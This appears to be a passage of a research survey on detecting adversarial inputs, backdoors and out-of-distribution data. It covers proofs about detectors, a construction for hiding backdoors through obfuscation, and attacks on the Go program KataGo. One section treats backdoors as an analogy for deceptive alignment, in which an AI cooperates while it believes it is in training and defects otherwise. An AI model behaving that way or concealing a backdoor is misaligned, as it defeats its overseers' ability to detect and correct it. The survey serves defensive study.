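None of these papers analyzes a game against an opponent, so applying their theorems to one is an inference from their definitions. In a two-player game, the next position the agent sees depends on its own move and the opponent's reply. If the opponent follows a fixed strategy, that strategy is part of the dynamics, and a new opponent is in effect a new environment. If the replies depend on earlier moves, the state can include the record of the game.

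On this reading, SeqRejectron covers an opponent whose play the developer has sampled beforehand. The unlabelled runs would be games between the expert and that opponent. Leaving out the expert's moves makes little sense in Go, because successive positions reveal them. The harder requirement is that the expert must play this opponent before the agent does.

Like Rejectron's guarantee, this one does not cover an opponent who adapts after the developer has fixed the stopping rule. Such an opponent can search for a position where the base policy and all the validators choose the same bad move. The developer selected the validators on the sampled games, so the validators may all be wrong in positions that did not occur in those games. Attackers of superhuman Go programs can adapt in this way because they train against the finished program.

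The 2024 theorem on asking for help covers adaptive opponents if the class of mentor policies has finite Littlestone dimension, because each input may then depend on everything before it. An opponent gains little by repeating a position, since the agent can learn the right move there by asking once. But the agent needs a mentor who knows that move, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. Such a mentor may be hard to find for a superhuman program.

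Local generalization is also doubtful in Go. A single stone can decide whether a large group survives, so two positions that look almost the same may need different moves. The distance between positions would therefore have to reflect their meaning. If each of the board's 361 points counts as a dimension, the 2025 bound implies that halving the share of moves on which the agent asks for help takes about 10^218 times as many moves.

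## Proofs about an adversary who chooses the input

An adversary with a copy of the detector can test candidate inputs in private and submit only one that passes, whereas a non-adversarial source, such as a camera in a new city, does not search for inputs that the detector misses.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten published detectors and evaded all of them. The detectors were supposed to catch adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs that are close to natural ones. For each detector, Carlini and Wagner wrote a loss function that is low when the network gives a wrong label and the detector does not flag the input, then searched for a small change to the image that minimised it. The most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a detector works.

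An adversary who may submit any input needs only one that the detector accepts, so a positive theorem has to restrict the adversary, for example by limiting how far it can move a natural input or by making it work with an input drawn at random.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose the adversary starts from a natural input x and may move it by at most a distance ε. For images, the distance can be the largest change to any pixel value, or the Euclidean distance between the two lists of pixel values. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such changes is not much easier than classifying the changed images correctly, even though a system that only has to detect them can decline to answer.

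His detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on an example x with correct label y if it labels x itself as y and, for every input within ε of x, either answers y or rejects. A classifier can't reject, so it is robust at ε/2 only if it answers y for every input within ε/2 of x. Tramèr builds such a classifier from the detector. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

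1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε on x, and an adversary has moved x to z, at most ε/2 away. The classifier then answers y in every case:

- If the detector accepts z, its label is y, because z is within ε of x.
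- If the detector rejects z, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x.
- The search may find a different accepted input, w. It is within ε/2 of z, which is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. The detector therefore labels w as y too.

A detector that is robust at ε on 90% of examples yields a classifier that is robust at ε/2 on at least 90%. The classifier is at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs.

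For example, suppose the natural readings are 0, with label A, and 10, with label B. A detector accepts readings within 1 of either and rejects everything else, so it is robust at distance 8. If an adversary moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects the new reading. The classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted readings only between 0 and 1, and correctly answers A. In the same way, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

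The construction is slow because of the search. If the adversary can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture by up to 4 of 256 levels, up or down, there are about 10^2931 pictures to search. For a neural network, no known shortcut is guaranteed to find an accepted one. But the construction needs no more training data, because it uses the finished detector unchanged and adds computation only when an input arrives.

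Tramèr also proves a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector. The detector rejects z whenever some input within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z. If z is within ε of x, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this point y because it is robust on x, so the detector either rejects z or answers y. The detector also rejects natural inputs on which the classifier is not robust, so it loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tramèr states the converse for every metric, but the proof needs a halfway point, which exists between pixel arrays with real-valued brightness but not between board positions that differ by a single stone.

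### A check on fourteen detectors

The theorem can be used to test whether a claim about a detector is plausible, because researchers have studied robust classifiers more thoroughly than robust detectors. Tramèr took 14 published detectors, worked out the classifier implied by each detector's reported results, and compared it with the best robust classifiers then known. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false alarm rate, the miss rate and the ordinary classification error to get an upper limit on the total error. One detector for small photographs had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, so its claimed accuracy under attack was at least 56%.

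In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier was more robust than the best known one. Four of the comparisons, all with Euclidean distance, were:

| Images | ε for the detector | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Small photographs | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Small photographs | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
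| Large photographs | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Some of the 12 cases are more suspicious than others, since the margins ranged from 2 to 74 percentage points. The largest margin came from a detector of altered digits whose claimed figure was 74% at a distance of 8.9. That distance is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an adversary could often have replaced one digit with another.

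The claims could still be true, because a detector paper might contain an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness, and lack of data seems to be the main obstacle. Most of the papers reported tests against fixed attacks only, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with attacks designed specifically for them.

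Certified results, which come with a proof, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier for small photographs was robust on 39% of images when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and the best certified detector was robust on 37% when each could change by up to 8/255.

### Where the reduction stops

The reduction needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the reduction does not cover adversarial patches, such as a printed sticker in the corner of a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not a distance of this kind. The reduction also assumes that the altered input keeps its original correct label. A photograph of an airplane has no correct label for a program that sorts cats from dogs, so the theorem does not imply that rejecting airplanes is hard.

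Many adversarial game states also differ from familiar ones by more than a small change. We could measure the distance between two Go positions by the number of board points on which they differ. After 100 moves against an unusual opponent, the position may differ from every self-play position on dozens of points. But a single stone can change the right move, and a detector that answers correctly both with and without that stone cannot be robust even at a distance of one stone. Tramèr's theorem therefore neither rules out a detector for such positions nor helps to build one.

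### A defender who can inspect the program

In other theoretical work, the adversary alters the program instead of the input. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and on almost no others. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes earlier work that used cryptography to hide a backdoor so that a user cannot tell whether the program has one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the defender the easier task of deciding, while the program is running, whether a particular input triggers the altered behaviour.

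They define the task as a game about a class F of yes-or-no functions:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh input from D, or f* and the trigger. It has to say which.

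The defender can read the function it receives and run it on more inputs from D, but it never sees the other function. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning that it can guarantee against every attacker, and guessing gives 50%.

The trigger has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so if the attacker can always find a suitable f*, the defender cannot beat 50% by looking at the input alone and must also use the function.

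With unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves open. The proof narrows this factor down: the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below 1/2. For d = 1,000:

| Share of inputs the backdoor may change | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
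|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| One in a thousand | 50% | 50.05% |

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game. The attacker has to stay within F, and in a class of limited complexity, a function's values elsewhere largely determine what it should do at the trigger. The defender can use those values to predict what f would have answered:

1. Draw m − 1 inputs from D and label them with the function received. From these, predict the answer for the input in question. A classical prediction method is wrong with probability at most d/m when the labels come from f.
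2. If the function is f*, some labels may be wrong. Take m just above 1/(5ε), so that a sample contains a wrong label with probability at most 1/5.
3. Repeat with r independent samples and take a majority vote. If most predictions differ from the function's actual answer, report a backdoor.
4. Samples with wrong labels spoil a quarter or more of the votes with probability at most e^(−r/200), which vanishes as r grows. Ordinary prediction errors spoil another quarter with probability at most 4d/m, so this limits the miss rate.
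5. If there is no backdoor, more than half the votes are wrong with probability at most 2d/m. The average of the two error rates is 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

If ε is one in a million, each vote uses 200,000 examples, and a prediction from correct labels is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. If ε is one in a thousand, each vote can use only 200 examples, which is too few for a class of dimension 1,000.

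No other method does much better in the second case. If F can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, and each input has probability 1/1,000, the attacker can fix the label of one, label the other 999 at random, and then flip the label of the trigger. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the defender learns nothing from it. The defender's only advantage is the one input with a fixed label, which comes up 0.1% of the time.

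For larger classes, the guarantee requires much rarer backdoors. With a VC dimension of one billion, the 98.5% guarantee requires a backdoor that changes at most one answer in a trillion, and each vote takes 200 billion examples. Christiano and colleagues also describe a defender that draws a single random function from F, favouring functions close to the one it received, and compares the two functions' answers. This defender has nearly the same guarantee, and they think approximations of it may need less computation in practice.

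### Why the trigger must be random

Hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger, or could see a random trigger before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the second case with the class of indicator functions, which return "yes" for exactly one input and "no" for all others. The class has VC dimension 1. Suppose there are 2^20 inputs, about a million, all equally likely.

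In the proper order, the attacker first commits to a function f that answers "yes" to one input, a. A trigger is then drawn at random. It is almost certainly not a, so f answers "no" to it. The attacker must then use the only function in the class that answers "yes" to the trigger. The defender can win all but about one game in a million by reporting a backdoor whenever the function answers "yes" to the input the defender receives.

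If the attacker sees the trigger first, it can choose an f that answers "yes" only to the trigger, and an f* that answers "yes" only to some other random input. The two functions disagree on just two inputs in a million. With or without the backdoor, the defender almost always sees a function that answers "yes" to one random input, and a different random input to which it answers "no", so the defender can do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor that was in f from the start, and nothing in f* shows where it was.

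### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method in the voting proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use it for each vote instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence. Sometimes defence takes much less computation than learning.

A decision tree, for instance, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. The defender reports a backdoor if the input reaches a leaf that random inputs reach with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

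This gives false alarms at most 1% of the time, because 1,000 such leaves have a total probability of at most 1%. It also catches triggers if ε is below 10^−10. The trigger reaches one leaf in f and another in f*, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. The share of these inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' probabilities, so this product is below 10^−10. The attacker chose f before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger's leaf in f has a probability above 1 in 100,000 at least 99% of the time. Its leaf in f* must then have a probability below 1 in 100,000, so the defender flags the trigger.

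Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the program reached its answer and never runs it on other inputs. They have few examples of mechanistic defences. A simple approach is to check whether any part of a logical formula is receiving an unusual combination of inputs. This can fail because a formula can contain a backdoor even when every combination is common at every part.

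Efficient defence is impossible for programs in general, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble programs so that, given two programs of equal size that behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled.

The attacker also needs a pseudorandom function, which one-way functions make possible. Its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. For any input x*, the attacker can make a punctured key that computes every output except the one at x*, which still looks like a coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key. The proof changes the program in stages, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

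1. The original f is a scrambled program that computes the pseudorandom function with its full key.
2. Replace the full key with a key punctured at x*, and write the correct output for x* into the program. The program behaves exactly as before, so scrambling hides the change.
3. Flip the output written in for x*. The correct output looks like a coin toss to anyone with only the punctured key, so they cannot tell it from the wrong one. The result is f*.

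An efficient defender therefore does hardly better than guessing, although the backdoor changes the program's output on only one input. A defender with unlimited time has enough information to do much better. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and a million bits are enough to describe any program in the class. The VC dimension is then at most a million, and this defender would lose with probability below 10^−22.

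At present this attack is only theoretical. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), mainstream obfuscation methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A faster method relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible.

### The complexity results of autumn 2026

The impossibility proof needs one-way functions, and a fast enough algorithm for hard problems would show that they do not exist. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, and stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

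The result does not refute either assumption. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly n·log log n/√(log n). This still grows faster than n^0.99, while a polynomial-time attack needs an exponent of order log n. The algorithm also gives nothing new for many other problems in NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check), because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

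Obfuscation needs somewhat stronger hardness assumptions than one-way functions do. The construction that Christiano and colleagues cite assumes that certain problems withstand attacks that take time 2^(n^c), for some small c > 0. Fortnow explains that the new result is far from giving attacks fast enough to break this assumption for every problem in NP. That would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

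A practical proof that P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP is easy to solve, would rule out one-way functions. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer. The question was still open when he wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) in November.

Particular encryption systems may be less secure. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Breaking one system would not show that one-way functions do not exist, but obfuscation depends on a few specific problems and would need a new construction if one of them turned out to be easy.

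### Blind spots that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system might learn to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stop cooperating when those cues are missing. In this analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative system, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which it does not cooperate.

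They consider the random trigger the weak point of the analogy. A deceptive system's behaviour would come from its architecture and training data, and it would not have to work for a randomly drawn trigger. They are also wary of defences that retrain on the system's own answers, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might detect the computation a system uses to conclude that it is no longer in training.

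Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, though it is more plausible that a trained network is hard to read in a looser sense. Developers also know more than the defender in the game, since they have the training data and a record of the training process. In the cryptographic attack, a defender who had the original key could compute the correct output and compare it with the actual one.

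*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a similar result for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. In experiments with four language models, a trigger rule with a simple secret became easier to install and to reconstruct at the same time. With a cryptographically hard rule, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance. The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which a developer looking for an unknown blind spot lacks.

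The backdoor game fits a game-playing agent's blind spots even less well, because an opponent picks the position and may pick one that self-play never produces. Even among self-play positions, the guarantee holds only on average. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the voting defender may miss up to 2% of random triggers. The missed triggers could all lie in one region with 2% of the probability, and an opponent who can choose the trigger would choose one there.

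Voting also works by finding exceptions. It compares the agent's answer with the one predicted from its answers elsewhere, and a planted backdoor stands out because it breaks the pattern. But with a blind spot that arises in training, the pattern itself may be wrong. If an agent misjudges a certain shape on the board because of a rule that works everywhere else, predictors trained on its other judgements may learn the same rule. They would then make the same mistake, and the defender would accept the position.

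## Experiments on where detectors succeed and fail

A model trained to estimate the density of its training images can give unfamiliar images higher density than familiar ones, contrary to what many researchers once expected. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this result for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher density to images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, than to images from CIFAR-10.

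The main model was Glow, an invertible network that computes an exact density for each image. Results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on house numbers. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of model behaved the same way, and stopping the training early would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving CIFAR-10 images higher density.

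### Why the house numbers scored higher

For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets. House numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it. Similarly, under a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, data with the same mean and half the standard deviation score 0.54 bits per dimension better than data from the Gaussian itself.

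A related explanation is that house numbers are simpler images. Pixels in smooth areas are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the picture shows. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that models like Glow learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to their training images. Detection improved when they changed the architecture to favour image content. Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity by comparing the model's density with one derived from a general image compressor.

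Neither explanation settles the dispute about typical sets, which is over whether the true CIFAR-10 distribution also gives house numbers high density. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' high densities for these images to estimation error, which can be hard to detect on ID data. In their example with a million equally likely ID outcomes, a model can give each of 100 OOD outcomes a higher probability than any ID outcome, while its average log-likelihood on ID data falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. Such errors could plausibly occur on simple images, because there are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones.

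They also trained a model to give specific OOD images low density, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with another type of model, and it could still give ID images high density. Models that avoid the failure therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce them. This suggests that estimation error causes the failure but doesn't prove it, since nobody can inspect the true distribution. The result also fits the impossibility theorems, because the ID images alone did not determine which of these models was right about house numbers.

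### Sources built to defeat a test

Zhang and colleagues illustrated their theorem about blind spots with a two-dimensional Gaussian and a detector that knows its exact density. They built two OOD sources:

- The first draws a point from the Gaussian and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flips the sign of the second. All its points then have coordinates with matching signs.
- The second moves each point to the diagonal without changing its distance from the centre. The point (0.2, 1.4), for example, moves to (1, 1).

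Neither change affects the distribution of densities, so the density test and the typicality test do no better than chance. By contrast, a rule that flags points with two equal coordinates detects every point from the second source with no false alarms. For the first source, a rule that flags points with matching signs also detects every point, but its false alarm rate is 50%.

They also ran an experiment on their result that a wrong model can detect OOD inputs better than the right one. They used a trained Glow model as the ID source so that the true density was known, and trained a second Glow model on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but was better at detecting photographs of celebrities' faces (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). Its errors had lowered the density it assigned to the faces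 more than the density it assigned to the ID images.

Li and colleagues found a similar conflict using a Gaussian model of the features of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Features are the numbers a network computes just before it chooses a label. As they replaced the fitted covariance matrix step by step with the identity matrix, the fit got worse but detection steadily improved.

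### What a classifier's features and confidence can reveal

Most working detectors use a classifier instead of a density model. Li and colleagues tested the two main types, those that measure how far an input's features are from familiar ones and those that measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label.

One test used a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When the network was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. A detector using Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class averages relative to the usual spread of the features, had an AUROC of 0.537.

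For four ImageNet classifiers, they also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both ID and OOD images. Even the oracle made errors on the harder OOD sets. They call these errors irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear rule might separate features that a linear one cannot. Their other finding, which does not depend on this claim, is that keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a designer would have to know what the outliers looked like to choose them.

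Detectors based on uncertainty failed in two ways. They could barely distinguish OOD images from ID photographs that contain several objects (AUROC about 0.6), because the labels of those photographs are uncertain. They also missed many OOD images because the models labeled them confidently. Across 14 models, the detectors missed over 60% of OOD images on average when they accepted 95% of ID images. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another with 96.3% accuracy, the miss rates were above 90% on two other collections of sentence pairs.

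They then tried the usual remedies:

- **Scale.** Larger models trained on more data did better, but slowly. For the largest, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC on a hard OOD set was still more than 5 points short of perfect.
- **Outlier exposure.** This method trains the classifier to be uncertain on a set of known outliers. It improved detection on most OOD sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which looked unlike the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by over 10%.
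- **An extra "unknown" class.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, the closest thing to a published reply, Balachandran (2026) accepts most of this. He calls his work complementary and finds a similar gap. In 19 settings with documents, text and images, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

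He also warns that a flawed benchmark can cause a bad score. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The supposedly OOD class, memos, was part of the data used to train the network and fit the detector, so the detector correctly scored memos as in-distribution. With memos removed and the network retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

### No detector wins everywhere

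Benchmarks usually divide OOD images into near, such as unknown species of a familiar kind of animal, and far, such as textures or digits. Near images are harder to detect. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that on 200 ImageNet classes, the detector ReAct had an AUROC of 0.82 on near images and 0.92 on far ones. The theorems about gaps would lead one to expect this, although they concern supports, not the rough similarity researchers use to sort datasets.

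*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, all with the same architecture and trained on ImageNet, but by different methods. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21%, far more than the detector or the training method alone. SCALE had the best average rank, but it came about fifth on a typical network. GRAM had the second-best average rank, ahead of ReAct, but in the *BootOOD* comparison it was far behind ReAct, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.71.

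Their results also qualify Li and colleagues' criticism. The simplest uncertainty score, the classifier's highest label probability, separated OOD images from ID images that the classifier labelled correctly with an AUROC of 0.91, but from those it mislabelled with an AUROC of only 0.68. The score was partly detecting classification errors, as Li and colleagues would predict. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.90 in both cases. So at least some detectors built on classifiers measure more than the classifier's uncertainty about the label.

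Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the architecture. They compared 22 scores on four sets of ID images and sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by measured distance. They ranked the scores by how many wrong answers a system would give as it abstained less often, instead of by AUROC. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on near images, and scores based on the geometry of its features did best on far ones. But for fine-tuned vision transformers, scores that measure how badly a simplified model reconstructs the features were among the best at every distance.

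The best of the 22 detection scores for a network could be partly predicted from the geometry of its features on its training data. A predictor fitted to one convolutional architecture and applied to another picked a shortlist of about eight scores. The performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score. On 47 ImageNet models, however, the predictor's shortlists did no better than random ones of the same size.

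The widest range of results for a single network comes from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They looked through ImageNet's own test images for objects that belong to none of its 1,000 classes and had got in by mistake. Annotators confirmed 655 of them. The table gives the miss rate for a strong classifier when it accepts 95% of ID images, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each OOD set:

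| OOD images | Best detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand for ID objects | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| Places | NNGuide | 25.3% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would perform in deployment, because a deployed system cannot switch detectors according to the OOD source. But the 655 images are also unusually hard, since ImageNet's annotators had already misjudged them.

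Knowing what the outliers are makes a large difference here too. Some models match images with written labels, which can include labels for things outside the known classes. With about 20,000 such labels suggested by a language model, the best of these models missed 51.3% of the 655 images. With the 522 correct labels, it missed 6.0%. The model's features were good enough to separate most of the images, but it lacked information about the OOD source, as the learner does in the impossibility proofs.

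### Training on one kind of image

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, but a medical classifier may train only on microscope slides. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a classifier loses the ability to recognise even obviously out-of-distribution images. If every training image is a slide, the features that mark an image as a slide do not help predict its label. The paper proves that a representation that keeps all the information about the label, and as little else as possible, contains no information about these features. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) adds that the standard benchmarks avoid this problem because their classes come from different visual settings, so cues about the setting also help predict the label.

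The study covered 11 image collections, including satellite images, playing cards and slides of colon tissue. The study's FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. With the colon classifier's highest label probability as the score, this rate averaged 53.0% over eight outside datasets. The abstract gives 53% for handwritten digits, but in the detailed results the rate is 38.2% for digits and 96.1% for photographs of textures. Energy, another common score, did worse on the outside images (70.7%) than on types of colon tissue left out of training (61.0%).

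Real networks do not collapse as completely as the theorem describes. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same colon network, had a rate of 12.5% on the outside images, so the network's features still carried much of the information needed to detect them. Yang and colleagues propose first checking each image against the features of a general network trained on many kinds of image. For ReAct on colon slides, this check cut the rate on outside images from 61.2% to 0.7% and hardly changed the rate on unknown tissue (39.0% before, 40.6% after). The general network alone did poorly on unknown tissue, with a rate of 67.4%. The check also helped much less on a collection of rock photographs, because unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, forced a loose threshold.

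### Average scores and a single missed input

An AUROC of 0.99 on one benchmark is consistent with a theorem that detection is impossible. A benchmark averages performance over inputs from a few natural sources, which are often well separated from the ID data. The theorems require good performance on every source in a family, including sources that repeat one input. Poor benchmark results do not confirm the theorems, because a detector can also fail due to bad features or a badly built test.

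A good average result can hide failures that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 OOD inputs, of which 9,900 score as less familiar than every ID input and the other 100 score as more familiar than every ID input. The AUROC is 0.99, and at a false alarm rate of 5% the miss rate is 1%. An attacker with a copy of the detector tests inputs from the same source in private and, on average, finds one that passes after 100 tries. If the attacker then submits that input 1,000 times, the miss rate on those submissions is 100% and the AUROC is 0.

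Better average performance slows this search but does not prevent it. If only one OOD input in 10,000 passed, the AUROC could be 0.9999, and the attacker would need 10,000 tries on average, which a computer may make in seconds. An attacker who uses the detector's scores to guide the search may need far fewer. Tramèr's check of 14 detectors suggests that published tests against deliberate attacks can also be too optimistic.

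A high AUROC is still some evidence of protection against weaker attackers. If a detector with a fixed threshold catches all of 10,000 independent inputs from some source, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on that source is below 0.03%. An attacker who can only submit random inputs from the source will rarely succeed. One who has no copy of the detector must test inputs on the deployed system, and would set off thousands of alarms on average before the first success, which gives the operator time to respond. Neither conclusion applies to inputs from a source that the benchmark did not sample. For a game-playing agent, the benchmark would have to sample the positions that future opponents will steer towards, and the developer does not know what those are.

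## Evidence from attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

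Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program could make only legal moves, and it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves and using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version of KataGo or one that used more search.

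### A program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while it still had a legal move outside territory that was provably its own, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the defended program and got a different attack, which works as follows:

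1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small inner group first, as amateurs do almost every time. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

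At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and this "cyclic" attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker used only 600 visits and loses to amateurs, so it does not win by playing better Go. It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them.

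People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and won over 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that handicap would beat practically anyone.

### Each defence and the attack that beat it

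In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker stopped winning, but it won again after further training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, a transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, because a network that processes the board in small neighbourhoods might misjudge large rings.

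The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker and any earlier attackers it was built from, as a share of the computation used to train the defender.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction on passing | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% | 10% |
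| Cyclic positions in training (May 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| The same (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
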